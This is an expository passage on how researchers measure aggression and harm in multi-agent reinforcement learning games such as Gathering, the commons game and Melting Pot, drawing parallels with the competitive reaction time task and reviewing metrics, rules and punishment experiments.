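Psychologists have long argued about a similar problem. In the competitive reaction time task, a participant plays a series of rounds against a fictitious opponent, and the winner of each round punishes the loser. The original version, from 1967, used electric shocks, and later versions mostly use blasts of noise. The experimenters usually set the wins, losses and incoming blasts in advance, and they treat louder or longer blasts from the participant as more aggressive.

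*Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (Elson, Mohseni and colleagues, 2014) found at least 13 ways of turning these settings into a score. Bushman and Baumeister, for example, added the volume and duration of only the first blast, reasoning that nothing had yet provoked the participant. Lindsay and Anderson multiplied volume by the logarithm of duration and averaged the result over 25 rounds. Carnagey and Anderson used the square root of duration instead. Anderson and Carnagey later let participants set only the volume, and reported both its average and the number of settings from 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale.

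These scores can rank the same people differently. Suppose one participant sets the volume to 9 in the first round and to 3 in the other 24, while another starts at 3 and then chooses 5 every time. The first participant scores as more aggressive on the opening blast (9 against 3) and on the number of very loud blasts (one against none), but the second scores as more aggressive on average volume (4.9 against 3.2).

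Elson and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying the published scoring methods to data from three experiments on digital games. Effect sizes and statistical significance differed greatly between methods, and the same data could lead to contradictory conclusions. They also noted that researchers often gave no reason for their choice of score, and that some seemed to have chosen it after collecting the data. Ferguson and colleagues had proposed a standard version in 2008, but few researchers had adopted it.

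*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the method. It argues that flexible procedures and scores let researchers test a wide range of hypotheses, and that there is little evidence of misuse. It accepts that researchers have to use this freedom with integrity, and recommends preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before running it). It also cites newer findings by Hyatt and colleagues as further support for the task's validity. In *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression*, Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues offered a free platform for running the task, with a scoring method derived from data.

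The defence is reasonable, and it applies to beams too. Researchers can use several fractions because each measures something different. Someone interested in unprovoked attacks could count only the firings an agent makes before another player first hits it, much as Bushman and Baumeister used only the opening blast. Someone interested in how much of an agent's time goes into firing might have good reason to divide by all steps. This becomes a problem when researchers call all of these numbers "aggressiveness" and readers compare them.

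Researchers who count beams have some advantages over psychologists who use the reaction time task. Critics complain that the task often gives participants no non-aggressive response, whereas an agent in Gathering always has seven actions besides firing. Participants may also copy the blasts they receive, and Elson and colleagues knew of no systematic study of how much of participants' behaviour this explains. An agent's firing may well depend on its rival's too, but a researcher can test this by running the same trained agent against a rival that never fires. Researchers can also rerun the same episodes and score them in any way they like, without recruiting anyone.

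### What a paper needs to report

For another researcher to reproduce a beam-use rate, a paper has to give at least the following:

- What it counts: choices of the beam action, beams that appear on the map, hits, or removals.
- Which steps it divides by, and whether the count includes firings outside those steps.
- Whether exploration and learning were on during measurement, with the random share of actions and the number of actions available.
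- How it combines players, episodes and separate training runs, and how many there were of each.
- The length and width of the beam, any cooldown, the number of hits needed for a removal, the removal time, and what happens when two players fire at each other in the same step.
- The exact version of the game code, including any changes the researchers made.

The 2017 paper gives the number of actions, the exploration schedule, the episode length and the two hits needed for a tag. It does not specify how solo firings were treated, whether exploration was used during measurement, or how long the "time horizon" was. McKee and colleagues describe their beams in much more detail, including the cooldown and the exact area covered, although they were studying how well agents cope with new maps and partners and did not need a beam-use rate.

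Publishing the log would help even more than a careful definition. If the log recorded the hits and each player's position, direction, chosen action and status at every step, a reader could calculate any of these rates and check whether a conclusion depends on which rate is used. A two-player episode of 1,000 steps needs only 2,000 short rows.

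## What a hit costs its victim

In the commons game, one hit removes a player for 25 steps. In a later game with similar apples, one hit takes 50 points from the victim, who earns one point per apple. In Territory, one of the Melting Pot games, two hits remove a player permanently. Ten hits would give the same count in all three games, although the victims would lose very different amounts.

### What the rules do to a player

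In the commons game, as in Gathering, both players lose only time when one tags the other. Earlier experiments with people used fines instead, letting participants pay a fee to reduce another participant's score. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* argues that a time-out is more realistic because it changes what happens in the game, not only the scores.

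Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) returned to fines in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They used two games with five players each. Harvest keeps the rule that an area picked bare never regrows. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste from its water supply. In both games, a hit takes 50 points from the victim and 1 from the shooter, and a miss takes none.

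The second edition of the Melting Pot suite, which has over 50 games, has the widest range of rules. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes what a hit does in most of the suite's games that have a beam. The table below gives the rules for five of them and for the earlier games. In all of these games, firing also uses up a step.

| Game | Hits needed | Time out of action | Fine to the victim | Cost to the shooter, besides the step |
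|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 2 | Set by the experimenter | None | None |
| Commons game | 1 | 25 steps | None | None |
| Harvest and Cleanup with fines | 1 | None | 50 | 1 for a hit, 0 for a miss |
| Clean Up (Melting Pot) | 1 | 50 steps | None stated | None stated |
| Commons Harvest (Melting Pot) | Not stated | Not stated, but victims return | None stated | None stated |
| Territory (Melting Pot 2.0) | 2 | Rest of the episode | None stated, but all its walls become unclaimed | None stated |
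| Allelopathic Harvest, first hit | 1 | 25 steps, frozen on the spot | None | 4-step wait before the next shot |
| Allelopathic Harvest, second hit within 50 steps | 1 more | 25 steps, off the map | 10 | 4-step wait before the next shot |
| Hidden Agenda | 1 | Rest of the episode, frozen on the spot | None stated | A vote on removing a player, if another player sees the shot |

In Allelopathic Harvest, a victim's loss depends on the time between hits. Sixteen players grow and eat berries worth one or two points each. The first hit leaves a visible mark that fades if nobody hits the victim again for 50 steps. A victim hit twice, 30 steps apart, loses 50 steps and 10 points. If the hits are 60 steps apart, it still loses 50 steps but no points.

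The victim loses much more from the fine than from the lost time. Berries ripen fastest when all 348 plants have the same colour, at no more than about 0.6 berries per step across the whole map. Split equally, that gives each player about one berry every 26 steps. A player with that share would miss about two berries in 50 steps, worth at most four points in total, so the fine more than triples the player's loss.

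### Games that share a name but not a beam

Cleanup exists in at least two versions. In the one that Hughes and colleagues described in 2018, a hit takes 50 points from the victim. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, it removes the victim for 50 steps. Agapiou and colleagues cite the 2018 paper immediately after describing the removal, so a reader who follows the citation will find a penalty of 50 points instead of 50 steps. A removed player loses 50 apples only if it would otherwise have picked one on every step.

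In Territory, players earn points from walls they paint in their own colour. The rules changed between the two editions of Melting Pot. In the 2021 edition, Leibo and colleagues write that a player zapped by another is out until the end of the episode, which suggests that one hit is enough. The 2022 rules require two hits. A newly painted wall also took 100 steps to start giving points in 2021 and takes 25 in 2022, so a player who loses its walls to a rival but stays in the game can now get back to earning points sooner.

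In all versions of the commons game, apples grow back faster near other apples, but the probabilities differ. In a dense patch, the chance that a missing apple returns on a given step is 10% in the original game, 5% in Harvest with fines and 2.5% in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, so the average wait is 10, 20 and 40 steps respectively. Players probably pick more slowly where apples return more slowly, so a victim who is out of the game for 25 steps could miss fewer apples in the later versions.

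In the Melting Pot games called "in the Matrix", a beam hit settles a round between two players and isn't an attack. Players collect tokens that stand for choices such as cooperating or defecting, and a hit gives both players the payoffs for the choices they have collected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, two committed cooperators get three points each. The 2021 edition then removed the player with the lower payoff from the game for 200 steps. The 2022 edition removes both players, for either 50 or 5 steps depending on the game. With the five-step removal, trained agents usually have more than 50 of these meetings in an episode, and a researcher who counted beam hits as aggression would find a lot of it among players who were cooperating.

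In Gift Refinements, a hit benefits the player it strikes. The shooter loses one raw token, and the target receives three refined ones if it has room for them. Each token is worth one point to whoever consumes it, so the target can gain three points from the hit.

### The peace metric

One way to go beyond counting beams is to measure how much playing time the hits cost. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* does this with its peace metric, the average number of players in the game per step:

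$$P = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{NT - D}{T}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $D$ is the number of steps spent out of the game, summed over all players. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over episodes.

Suppose that 12 players play for 1,000 steps, and that there are 40 tags of 25 steps each, one after another without overlap. Without any tags there would be 12,000 player-steps. The tags take away 40 × 25 = 1,000 of them, so

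$$P = \frac{12{,}000 - 1{,}000}{1{,}000} = 11.0.$$

Someone watching the game would see one player out and 11 in at every step, which matches the average of 11.0. The average would be the same if the tags overlapped, with two players out for half of the episode and nobody out for the other half.

If there are $K$ tags of $L$ steps each, and none of them runs past the end of the episode, the formula becomes

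$$P = N - \frac{KL}{T}.$$

In a 1,000-step episode, each tag that removes a player for 25 steps lowers peace by 0.025. If the removal time doubled to 50 steps and the number of tags stayed at 40, peace would fall from 11 to 10. A count of firings or hits would not change, so the peace metric is a useful addition to it.

The meaning of a peace value $P$ depends on the number of players $N$. A peace of 1.5 would be very low in a game for twelve, but in a game for two it means that each player is out for a quarter of the time on average. Dividing $P$ by $N$ gives the average share of time that a player is in the game, which is easier to compare between games.

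The metric leaves out misses. Twelve agents could fire on every step without hitting anyone and have a perfect score of 12.

The peace measure also leaves out fines. Nobody is out of the game in Harvest with fines, so peace would stay at 5, its maximum with five players, even if every player lost hundreds of points. Hughes and colleagues kept three of the measures from the commons game paper (total reward, equality and sustainability) but did not use peace. They reused the letter $P$ for the number of waste cells that players clean in Cleanup.

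The total number of tags doesn't show who fired or who was hit. The 40 tags in the example could have come from one agent or from all twelve. If they were split evenly between two players, each would miss half the episode. If they were spread evenly over all twelve, each would miss about 83 steps. Researchers could fix this by reporting the time each player spends out of the game.

The peace metric counts every lost step equally, whether the victim would have spent it among plenty of apples or on bare ground. In the commons game, peace fell late in training while the group's total harvest rose, so lower peace doesn't have to mean fewer apples overall.

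### A first estimate of the loss

To turn lost time into lost reward, we can multiply the removal time by the victim's picking rate, meaning the apples it collects per step while it is in play. If the game also has a fine, it goes on top:

$$\text{loss} \approx K\,(Lv + f)$$

where $v$ is the picking rate, $f$ is the fine and $K$ is the number of times the penalty applies. In Gathering, $K$ is half the number of hits, provided every tag is completed.

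Suppose a player would pick 0.1 apples per step if never hit, or 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps, but is hit ten times. In Gathering with a removal time of 25 steps, it loses 12.5 apples. In the commons game it loses 25, because each hit is a tag. In Melting Pot's Clean Up it loses 50. In Harvest with fines it loses 500 points, 40 times the loss in Gathering, and finishes 400 points below zero.

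Removal and fines also affect the rest of the group differently. When a tag keeps a player from picking an apple, another player can still pick it. The 50 points taken by a fine go to nobody, and the shooter also loses a point, so each hit lowers the group's total by 51. Hughes and colleagues report that fines hugely reduced collective reward in Harvest, even in groups that had learned to harvest sustainably.

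The estimate assumes that the victim would have kept picking apples at its usual rate. An agent guarding a patch hits players who are close to apples and would probably have picked more than usual, in which case the estimate is too low. If the patch was nearly empty, the estimate is too high. For example, a player that usually picks 0.2 apples per step would lose five over 25 steps by this calculation, but it could lose at most three if only three were within reach and none were growing back.

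The victim may also lose its position. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, the apples grow in a room with two entrances, and the two players who start inside are both needed to guard it. Agapiou and colleagues explain that a player who is zapped out never gets back in, because it has to go through a narrow corridor where a player inside can easily zap it again. Suppose a player inside picks 0.2 apples per step and is zapped out for good at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode. It loses 800 steps of picking, or 160 apples, even if the removal itself lasts only a moment. Its partner is also worse off, since it now has to guard both entrances alone.

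The formula can fail completely in team games. Hidden Agenda has four crewmates, who collect gems, and one impostor, who can freeze crewmates. All crewmates receive the same reward at the end, so a frozen crewmate still gets the full reward if its team wins, while one hit may contribute to a loss for the whole team. The harm from a hit depends on how much it changed the team's chance of winning, not on a picking rate.

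Removal time multiplied by picking rate is still a good first estimate of the victim's loss, because calculating it requires only the log of an ordinary episode. Replaying the episode without the hit would give a better estimate.

### Why scarcity can raise the count and lower the loss

The 2017 study found that agents fire more when apples are scarce. Whether they also do more damage depends on how we measure it. In an invented example, a player is tagged ten times in a game with plenty of apples and thirty times in a game where they are scarce. Each tag lasts 25 steps and an episode lasts 1,000.

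| | Plentiful apples | Scarce apples |
|---|---|---|
| Apples the victim picks per step in play | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Apples it would pick without any tags | 200 | 20 |
| Tags | 10 | 30 |
| Steps out of the game | 250 | 750 |
| Apples lost | 50 | 15 |
| Share of its apples lost | 25% | 75% |

The number of tags triples. The victim's loss falls from 50 apples to 15, because it would have picked far fewer apples even without being tagged, but the loss as a share of what it would have picked rises from a quarter to three quarters.

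A researcher could truthfully report either that scarcity made these agents three times as harmful or that it cut the harm by more than two thirds. Beam-use rates like those of Leibo and colleagues can't show which is closer to what happened in their game.

The relative loss triples exactly as the count does, and this isn't a coincidence. If a victim's picking rate is constant, it cancels out:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{KLv}{Tv} = \frac{KL}{T}$$

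The relative loss is the share of the episode that the victim spends out of the game. Over all players, these losses add up to $N - P$, the amount by which peace falls short of its maximum. In the earlier example with twelve players, peace was 11.0, so the relative losses add up to 1, the same total as if one player had missed the whole episode. Peace can therefore serve as a rough measure of relative loss, but it contains no information about absolute loss.

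Relative loss seems the better measure for comparing scarce and plentiful versions of the same game, since absolute loss tends to look small wherever there are few apples to lose. Absolute loss is better for comparing a tag with a fine, or for adding up the damage to players who earn very different amounts. Readers can calculate both if a paper reports the victim's loss and what the victim would have earned without the hit.

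Unlike removal, a fine takes the same number of points whether apples are scarce or plentiful, and it can exceed the victim's whole harvest. One hit in Harvest with fines takes 50 points, which is a quarter of the harvest for a player who would otherwise collect 200 apples and two and a half times the harvest for one who would collect 20.

### When a player can only leave once

Counts reflect harm least well when removal is permanent. In the commons game, a tagged player comes back after 25 steps and anyone can tag it again, up to about 38 times in 1,000 steps. With eleven possible victims, one agent could in principle land more than 400 hits. In Territory: Open, which has nine players, an agent can remove each of the other eight only once. Each removal takes two hits, so the agent can hit players at most 16 times in an episode, however aggressive it is.

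Victims lose the most when they are removed early. Each painted wall that has started producing points earns its owner an average of 0.01 points per step, so a player with 20 of them earns 0.2 points per step. If two hits remove that player at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode, it loses 180 points. If two hits remove it at step 900, it loses only 20. The early removal takes away as much playing time as 36 tags in the commons game.

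Suppose an agent removes all eight rivals by step 100 without missing a shot, and each rival would otherwise have kept 20 walls that together earned it 0.2 points per step. The rivals lose 1,440 points in total. The agent has fired 16 times, and if it stops once no rivals are left, its firing rate over the whole episode is 1.6%. At the end of training, the agents in the 2017 experiments would have fired at a rate of 1.25% by chance alone. In the commons game, players with the same income would lose only 80 points in total from 16 hits.

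Hidden Agenda allows even fewer hits. The impostor wins as soon as only one of the four crewmates is still active, so three successful shots are enough to end the game.

Players in Territory can also use the beam on walls, and two zaps destroy a wall permanently. An agent that destroys a rival's reward-producing wall at step 100 deprives the rival of about nine points without hitting any player. A count of hits on players would omit this, while a count of firings would include both shots but not show what they hit.

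But a permanent removal isn't always a large harm. One of the Territory: Open test scenarios in Melting Pot places a single trained agent among eight players who do nothing. Agapiou and colleagues consider it rational for the agent to claim most of the walls, or all of them if it zapped out its potential competitors at the start. Removing all eight would take 16 hits, the maximum possible. The idle players would lose no points, because they would never have claimed a wall.

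## When tagging rises and the group does better

In Gathering, apples grow back whatever the players do, so a tag mostly affects who gets to pick them. But in the commons game, players can destroy the supply for the rest of the episode. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues trained twelve agents in this game and tracked tagging alongside the harvest. The group did worst after the agents had mostly stopped tagging, and it recovered as tagging spread.

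### How overpicking kills a patch

The chance that an apple regrows in a given spot depends on how many apples are within two cells of that spot.

| Apples within two cells | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Suppose a patch has five such places in the shape of a plus sign, with no other apples nearby. If three apples are left, the two empty places each have a 5% chance of regrowth per step, so the patch produces 0.1 apples per step on average. If only two are left, the three empty places each have a 1% chance, and production falls to 0.03. A player who always leaves three apples can pick about 100 from this patch in 1,000 steps, while one who strips it immediately gets five.

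Now suppose a player takes one of the last three apples. The patch needs about 33 steps to get back to three, and in that time a patient player would have picked 3.3 apples. A player with the patch to itself therefore loses 3.3 apples to gain one. If twelve players share the patch equally, the one who takes the extra apple still gains one but bears only a twelfth of the loss, or about 0.28 apples. Overpicking then pays for each of them, although it costs the group more than it brings in. With three players, each one's share of the loss would be 1.1 apples, and it would no longer pay. (This leaves out discounting.)

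Perolat and colleagues put a single agent on a small map, where a player moving at random sometimes picks every apple, and it learned to pick patiently along a nearly optimal sustainable route. They ran the main experiment on a larger map, which one agent can't clear of apples alone but several easily can.

Each of the twelve agents on the larger map had its own small network and learned only from its own rewards, using the same deep Q-learning method as the agents in Gathering. One hit removed a player for 25 steps. The beam was five cells wide, but Perolat and colleagues give its length as 10 cells in one place and 20 in another. They also give two episode lengths, 1,000 and 1,100 steps. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between these settings, and a beam twice as long could hit considerably more players.

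### Three phases of training

The researchers measured the group's total reward, its peace (the average number of players in the game per step) and its sustainability (the average step at which players collect their apples). If players pick at an even pace, sustainability is about 500 when they keep picking for 1,000 steps and about 250 when they strip the map by step 500.

Perolat and colleagues divide training into three phases, which they call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

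| Phase | Episodes | Tagging | Apples on the map | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | Falls | Plentiful all episode | Close to its highest level |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Largely abandoned | Gone about halfway through | Drops to less than half the starting level |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Rises steadily | Last all episode | Recovers to slightly above the starting level |

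At the start of training, agents wandered at random and picked whatever apples they came across, which left plenty to regrow. They then learned to head for the denser patches. They found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped doing it, so peace rose.

Some of this early rise in peace probably came from the training schedule, which cut the share of random actions from 100% to 10%, as in the Gathering experiments. If nobody were ever removed, twelve agents acting entirely at random would fire about 1,500 times in a 1,000-step episode, and random firings would fall to about 150 by the end of the schedule. Peace would therefore have risen somewhat even if no agent had learned anything about the beam.

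During the tragedy phase, the agents had become so good at picking apples that the apples had no time to grow back. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. In one episode from this phase, recorded after 1,100 episodes of training, the map had no apples left by about step 500.

Agents then learned to tag rivals where apples were very scarce, so they could take apples the rivals would otherwise have taken. As training continued, they began to tag where apples were more and more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while total reward and sustainability recovered. In a recording made after 3,900 episodes of training, apples lasted for the whole episode.

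The earlier group had fewer tags but was not better off. A researcher with only the tag counts from these two recordings would probably think it was doing better. The counts could still be an accurate record of conflict, since the later agents were keeping one another away from apples.

The relation between apples and tagging also looks different from the one in Gathering, where the experimenters set the scarcity and agents fired more when apples were scarcer. In the commons game, the agents affect the supply themselves, and the mature group had both more apples and more tagging than the group in the tragedy phase. According to Perolat and colleagues, agents started tagging because apples were scarce, and the tagging then helped to bring the apples back. If so, someone who plotted tags against apples over these two phases might wrongly conclude that abundance causes aggression.

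It is hard to tell how reliable the timing of the phases is, because the published caption of the main training plot doesn't give the number of runs averaged. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked for that number in a review the conference published online.

### Fewer pickers

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer players picking at once. For example, if peace falls from 12 to 9, a quarter of the players are out on average. In a 1,000-step episode, this takes 120 tags of 25 steps each, or ten per player. The group then picks more slowly even if no player slows down while in the game.

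Perolat and colleagues tested the role of the beam by repeating the training with tagging disabled. Sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents frequently stripped the map before the end of the episode. The comparison matters because total reward could have fallen and recovered simply as agents learned to pick better. However, the reported difference is in sustainability, which depends on when players pick apples, not on how many they get.

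Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, provide further evidence that the number of pickers matters. They trained agents in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, which has similar apples, and increased the number of players from one to seven, one at a time. With two to four players, the group did well in all five training runs. With five to seven, agents quickly ate all the apples and the harvest collapsed. A single player collected more than any larger group did in total.

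Later in the experiment, Willis and colleagues made the seven agents share their rewards, and the agents learned to pick more sustainably. When they shared all rewards equally, each would still have earned more if one agent had picked alone, using the policy learned in the single-player game, while the other six stood idle in an empty corner.

Willis and colleagues changed the number of players directly, so their results don't depend on anyone's aim or willingness to fire. Their groups of five to seven collapsed even though players in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest can zap one another, which shows that having a beam available isn't enough to save the apples. They don't report how often their agents fired, so we can't tell whether the groups stayed peaceful or fought without removing enough pickers.

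A group can also recover without removing anyone, by sharing rewards. The group of seven agents earned an average of 208 points per episode when each agent kept 46% of its own reward and divided the rest among the others, and 540 when each kept 29%. An agent that receives part of everyone else's harvest also bears more of the loss from a ruined patch, so it has less reason to take the last apples.

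### Beams without a recovery

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten agents in a recreation of the commons game with a time-out beam. Like the 2017 agents, these learned by deep Q-learning. They trained for 10,000 episodes, whereas the 2017 group began to recover after about 1,500. The average harvest peaked early at about 67 apples per agent and then declined to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. These agents appear to have entered the tragedy phase and stayed there.

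Wu and Silva don't investigate why their result differed from the 2017 one. Their agents could see only five cells in each direction, whereas those in the 2017 experiment saw 20 cells ahead, which may have made it harder to spot and tag a rival before it reached the apples. The number of agents differed too. The 2017 result shows that a group can recover when its agents learn to tag, but other researchers can't assume that this will happen in their own version of the game.

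Wu and Silva also trained agents that rated one another. Each agent's reward included its own reputation, which fell if others saw it take one of the last apples in view or fire at a player in good standing. These agents collected more than 110 apples each on average, and both peace and sustainability were higher than without reputation. More peace accompanied a larger harvest, the reverse of the 2017 result. But the reward discouraged overpicking as well as most firing, so we can't conclude that the agents harvested more because they fired less.

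Beams that fine the victim lack the main advantage of beams that remove it, because the victim can keep picking. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used a version of Commons Harvest with seven agents, in which the shooter loses 1 point for firing and the victim loses 50 for being hit. They trained some agents to dislike earning more or less than others. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead. When these agents had full information about one another's rewards, they almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total return fell to an average of −1,935 points.

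Each hit lowers the group's score by 51 points, so if hits caused nearly all of this loss, there must have been at least 38 per episode. In the 2017 commons game, 38 hits would have kept about one player out at a time and taken no points from anyone. The same hit count could therefore accompany slightly less overpicking in one game and a loss of nearly 2,000 points in the other.

Perolat and colleagues had argued that time-outs are more realistic than fines, but one of the NIPS reviewers thought the two might simply create different incentives and asked how learning would change if a tag led to a fine instead. Mohamed and colleagues don't quite provide this comparison, because their agents also had different goals from the 2017 agents. It would require training the same twelve learners on the same map, once with time-outs and once with fines.

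### One agent with a beam

Removing players can also help the apples last by keeping rivals out of an area. To study this, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents tag. That agent learned to control a territory and use its beam to keep the others out. In one typical episode, it held the lower left corner of the map.

The tagging agent moved around a smaller area than the others but collected more apples. It generally kept apples growing in its territory, while the eleven agents without beams usually stripped the rest, which was most of the map.

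In the example of the five-place patch, an agent that keeps everyone else out will get all the future apples, so it loses 3.3 by taking one too many. The agents outside share their patches, so any apple that one agent leaves may go to another. The owner and the outsiders can therefore treat their apples differently even if they are equally selfish.

Perolat and colleagues compare this with real fisheries, including lobster fisheries, where people have divided the water into territories. People have also formed territories in laboratory games much like this one. The researchers note that people usually reach such arrangements by bargaining and appealing to officials, which their agents cannot do.

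Judged by tag counts, one agent in this experiment was aggressive and eleven were peaceful. The aggressive agent kept the others out of part of the map, so they lost the apples they could have picked there. But the peaceful agents destroyed most of the apple supply. They might have stripped that territory too if they had entered it, so the size of their loss depends on what we assume would have happened without the beam.

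### How walls increased inequality

Perolat and colleagues also tested what happened when all twelve agents could tag but some maps were easier to defend than others. They made four maps:

- One had walled regions with a single entrance each.
- Another also had single entrances, but its top left region had more closely packed apples, which grew back faster.
- A third had two extra entrances to each region.
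- The last had no interior walls.

Rewards were more unequal on the maps where agents could exclude one another more easily. On the maps with single entrances, an agent that learned early how to hold a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the regions were equally productive, but never did when one region was richer. Early leaders had no lasting advantage on the map with extra entrances or on the one without walls.

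The researchers scored equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of how unequally rewards are distributed. In a group of twelve, the score ranges from 1, when all players earn the same, to about 0.08, when one player earns everything.

A group can do better on total reward while most of its members do worse, so the equality score is needed alongside it. Suppose twelve players each collect 60 apples. One of them then takes over the best region and collects 400, while the other eleven fall to 40 each. The average rises from 60 to 70, but eleven of the twelve players now collect a third fewer apples, and the equality score falls from 1 to about 0.61.

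Tag counts would probably be a poor measure of this kind of exclusion. An agent can cover a single doorway with one beam, and it doesn't need to hit rivals again once they have learned to stay away. On an open patch, it has to deal with rivals from every direction. The most effective exclusion could therefore produce fewer tags than a failed attempt to hold open ground. Perolat and colleagues don't report tags separately for each map, so this remains a guess.

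### What happens when each player can choose to tag

Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to find out whether the mature group had reached a good outcome. These diagrams, which the economist Thomas Schelling introduced, show how the reward for each of two choices depends on how many other people make the same choice. Here the choice was between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. They ran games with different mixtures of the two policies and recorded the average reward for each type.

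After 3,000 episodes of training, a player earned more by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. If every player makes it, all twelve tag, and no player can gain by being the only one to stop. Yet the average reward was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers. (One of the NIPS reviewers thought the peak in the diagram looked closer to six non-taggers.)

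The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the same pattern.

| Non-taggers | Taggers | Reward per tagger | Reward per non-tagger | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 60 | – | 60 |
| 6 | 6 | 90 | 59 | 74.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 100 | 58 | 75.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 130 | 40 | 55 |
| 12 | 0 | – | 30 | 30 |

When seven of the twelve players don't tag, each of those seven gets 58. If one of them switches to tagging, that player gets 90. The other six have the same incentive to switch, and the process ends with all twelve tagging and getting 60 each. The average has fallen from 75.5 to 60, so the group now has too much tagging. But with no tagging, the players in this example would get only 30 each.

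The outcome with the highest average isn't necessarily best for most players. At the peak in the table, the seven non-taggers get slightly less than they would if everyone tagged, while the five taggers get far more. Perolat and colleagues found that once there were more than five non-taggers, each switch from tagging to not tagging helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. In their results, the average also peaked at seven non-taggers, and taggers earned more than non-taggers there.

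In the diagram from earlier in training, after 500 episodes, by contrast, whenever one more player switched from tagging to not tagging, the rewards of all the others fell, whether they tagged or not. Agents in the main experiment were giving up the beam at about this stage, presumably because each learned only from its own apples and received no reward if tagging a rival left more apples for the other ten players.

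Choosing not to tag is therefore different from cooperating. Willis and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for Commons Harvest that compared restrained picking with greedy picking, in which agents typically took the last apple in a patch. Greedy picking always gave the individual a higher reward, but the group's total rose with every player that chose restraint and was highest when all seven did. In the 2017 diagram for tagging, the group does best with an intermediate number of taggers. Sorting policies in the commons game by beam use, as Leibo and colleagues' formal definition does for Gathering, would count a greedy picker that never fires as a cooperator.

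## Zaps used as punishment

In the commons game, the beam helped the group by removing pickers and keeping rivals out of a territory. A beam can also protect apples if players who strip a patch tend to get hit for it and learn to leave the last apples alone. A high hit count could then come from a group that is enforcing a rule.

Whether breaking the rule pays depends on the cost of a hit and on how much the offence changes the chance of one. Let $g$ be what a player gains by over-picking once and $h$ what it loses from a hit. Let $p_1$ be the chance that someone hits it after it over-picks, and $p_0$ the chance that someone would have hit it anyway. Restraint pays if

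$$(p_1 - p_0)\,h > g.$$

In the earlier example of twelve players sharing a patch, a player who took one apple too many made a net gain of about 0.72 apples. A fine of 50 points outweighs that gain if over-picking raises the chance of a hit by 1.5 percentage points. A player who picks 0.1 apples per step loses only 2.5 apples when removed for 25 steps, so the chance of a hit would have to rise by about 29 percentage points. If the others hit a player equally often whether or not it over-picks, $p_1$ equals $p_0$, and the hits give it no reason to hold back, however frequent they are.

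### People who paid to fine one another

Researchers tested punishment in grid games with people before they tested it with learning agents. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen and three co-authors had groups of five people move around a 29-by-29 grid on a computer and collect tokens worth two cents each. Tokens grew back at a rate that depended on how many remained. In a four-minute period, a group that collected everything at once would get little more than the 210 tokens it started with, while a patient group could expect up to about 665.

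In some periods, players could fine each other by paying one token to take two from another player. In some, they could exchange text messages before the period began. Each of the 33 groups played three periods with fines only, messages only, or both, keeping the same arrangement for all three, and three periods with neither.

Groups that started with neither fines nor messages cleared the screen of tokens within about 90 seconds. Fines alone did not help. In a regression over all periods, allowing fines was associated with about 4 more tokens per group, with a standard error of 22, while allowing messages was associated with 92 more.

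These fines were mostly sanctions, meaning that players fined others for what they had done. In groups that couldn't talk, players said afterwards that they had fined others for going too fast or having too many tokens, and the record of fines confirmed this. But fined players in those groups went on to harvest no differently from anyone else, while those in groups that could talk slowed down. Janssen and his co-authors suggest that players who are fined without an explanation don't know what they did wrong, since the objection could be to the amount they took, the place or the speed. *Punish and Voice* also found that punishment raised cooperation when players combined it with a signal of the norm.

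The number of fines would have been a poor measure of how well a group kept its rules. Groups with messages harvested more than groups without them, yet averaged fewer fines, about 2.0 per period compared with about 3.1. The direct cost was small even in groups without messages, at three tokens per fine or about nine tokens per period. Some of the fines were probably retaliation, since players in groups without messages fined someone back 13% of the time after being fined.

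Fines had worked better in earlier experiments, in which people made one harvesting decision per round. They raised the gross harvest, though their cost often exceeded the gain. In some experiments, punishers target cooperative members of the group, as Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) note in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*.

### Agents that dislike falling behind

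Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents a reason to punish. They took a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who used it to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of $N$ players, player $i$ receives the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $r_j$ is another player's. The middle term is a penalty for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The last term is a penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. They got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

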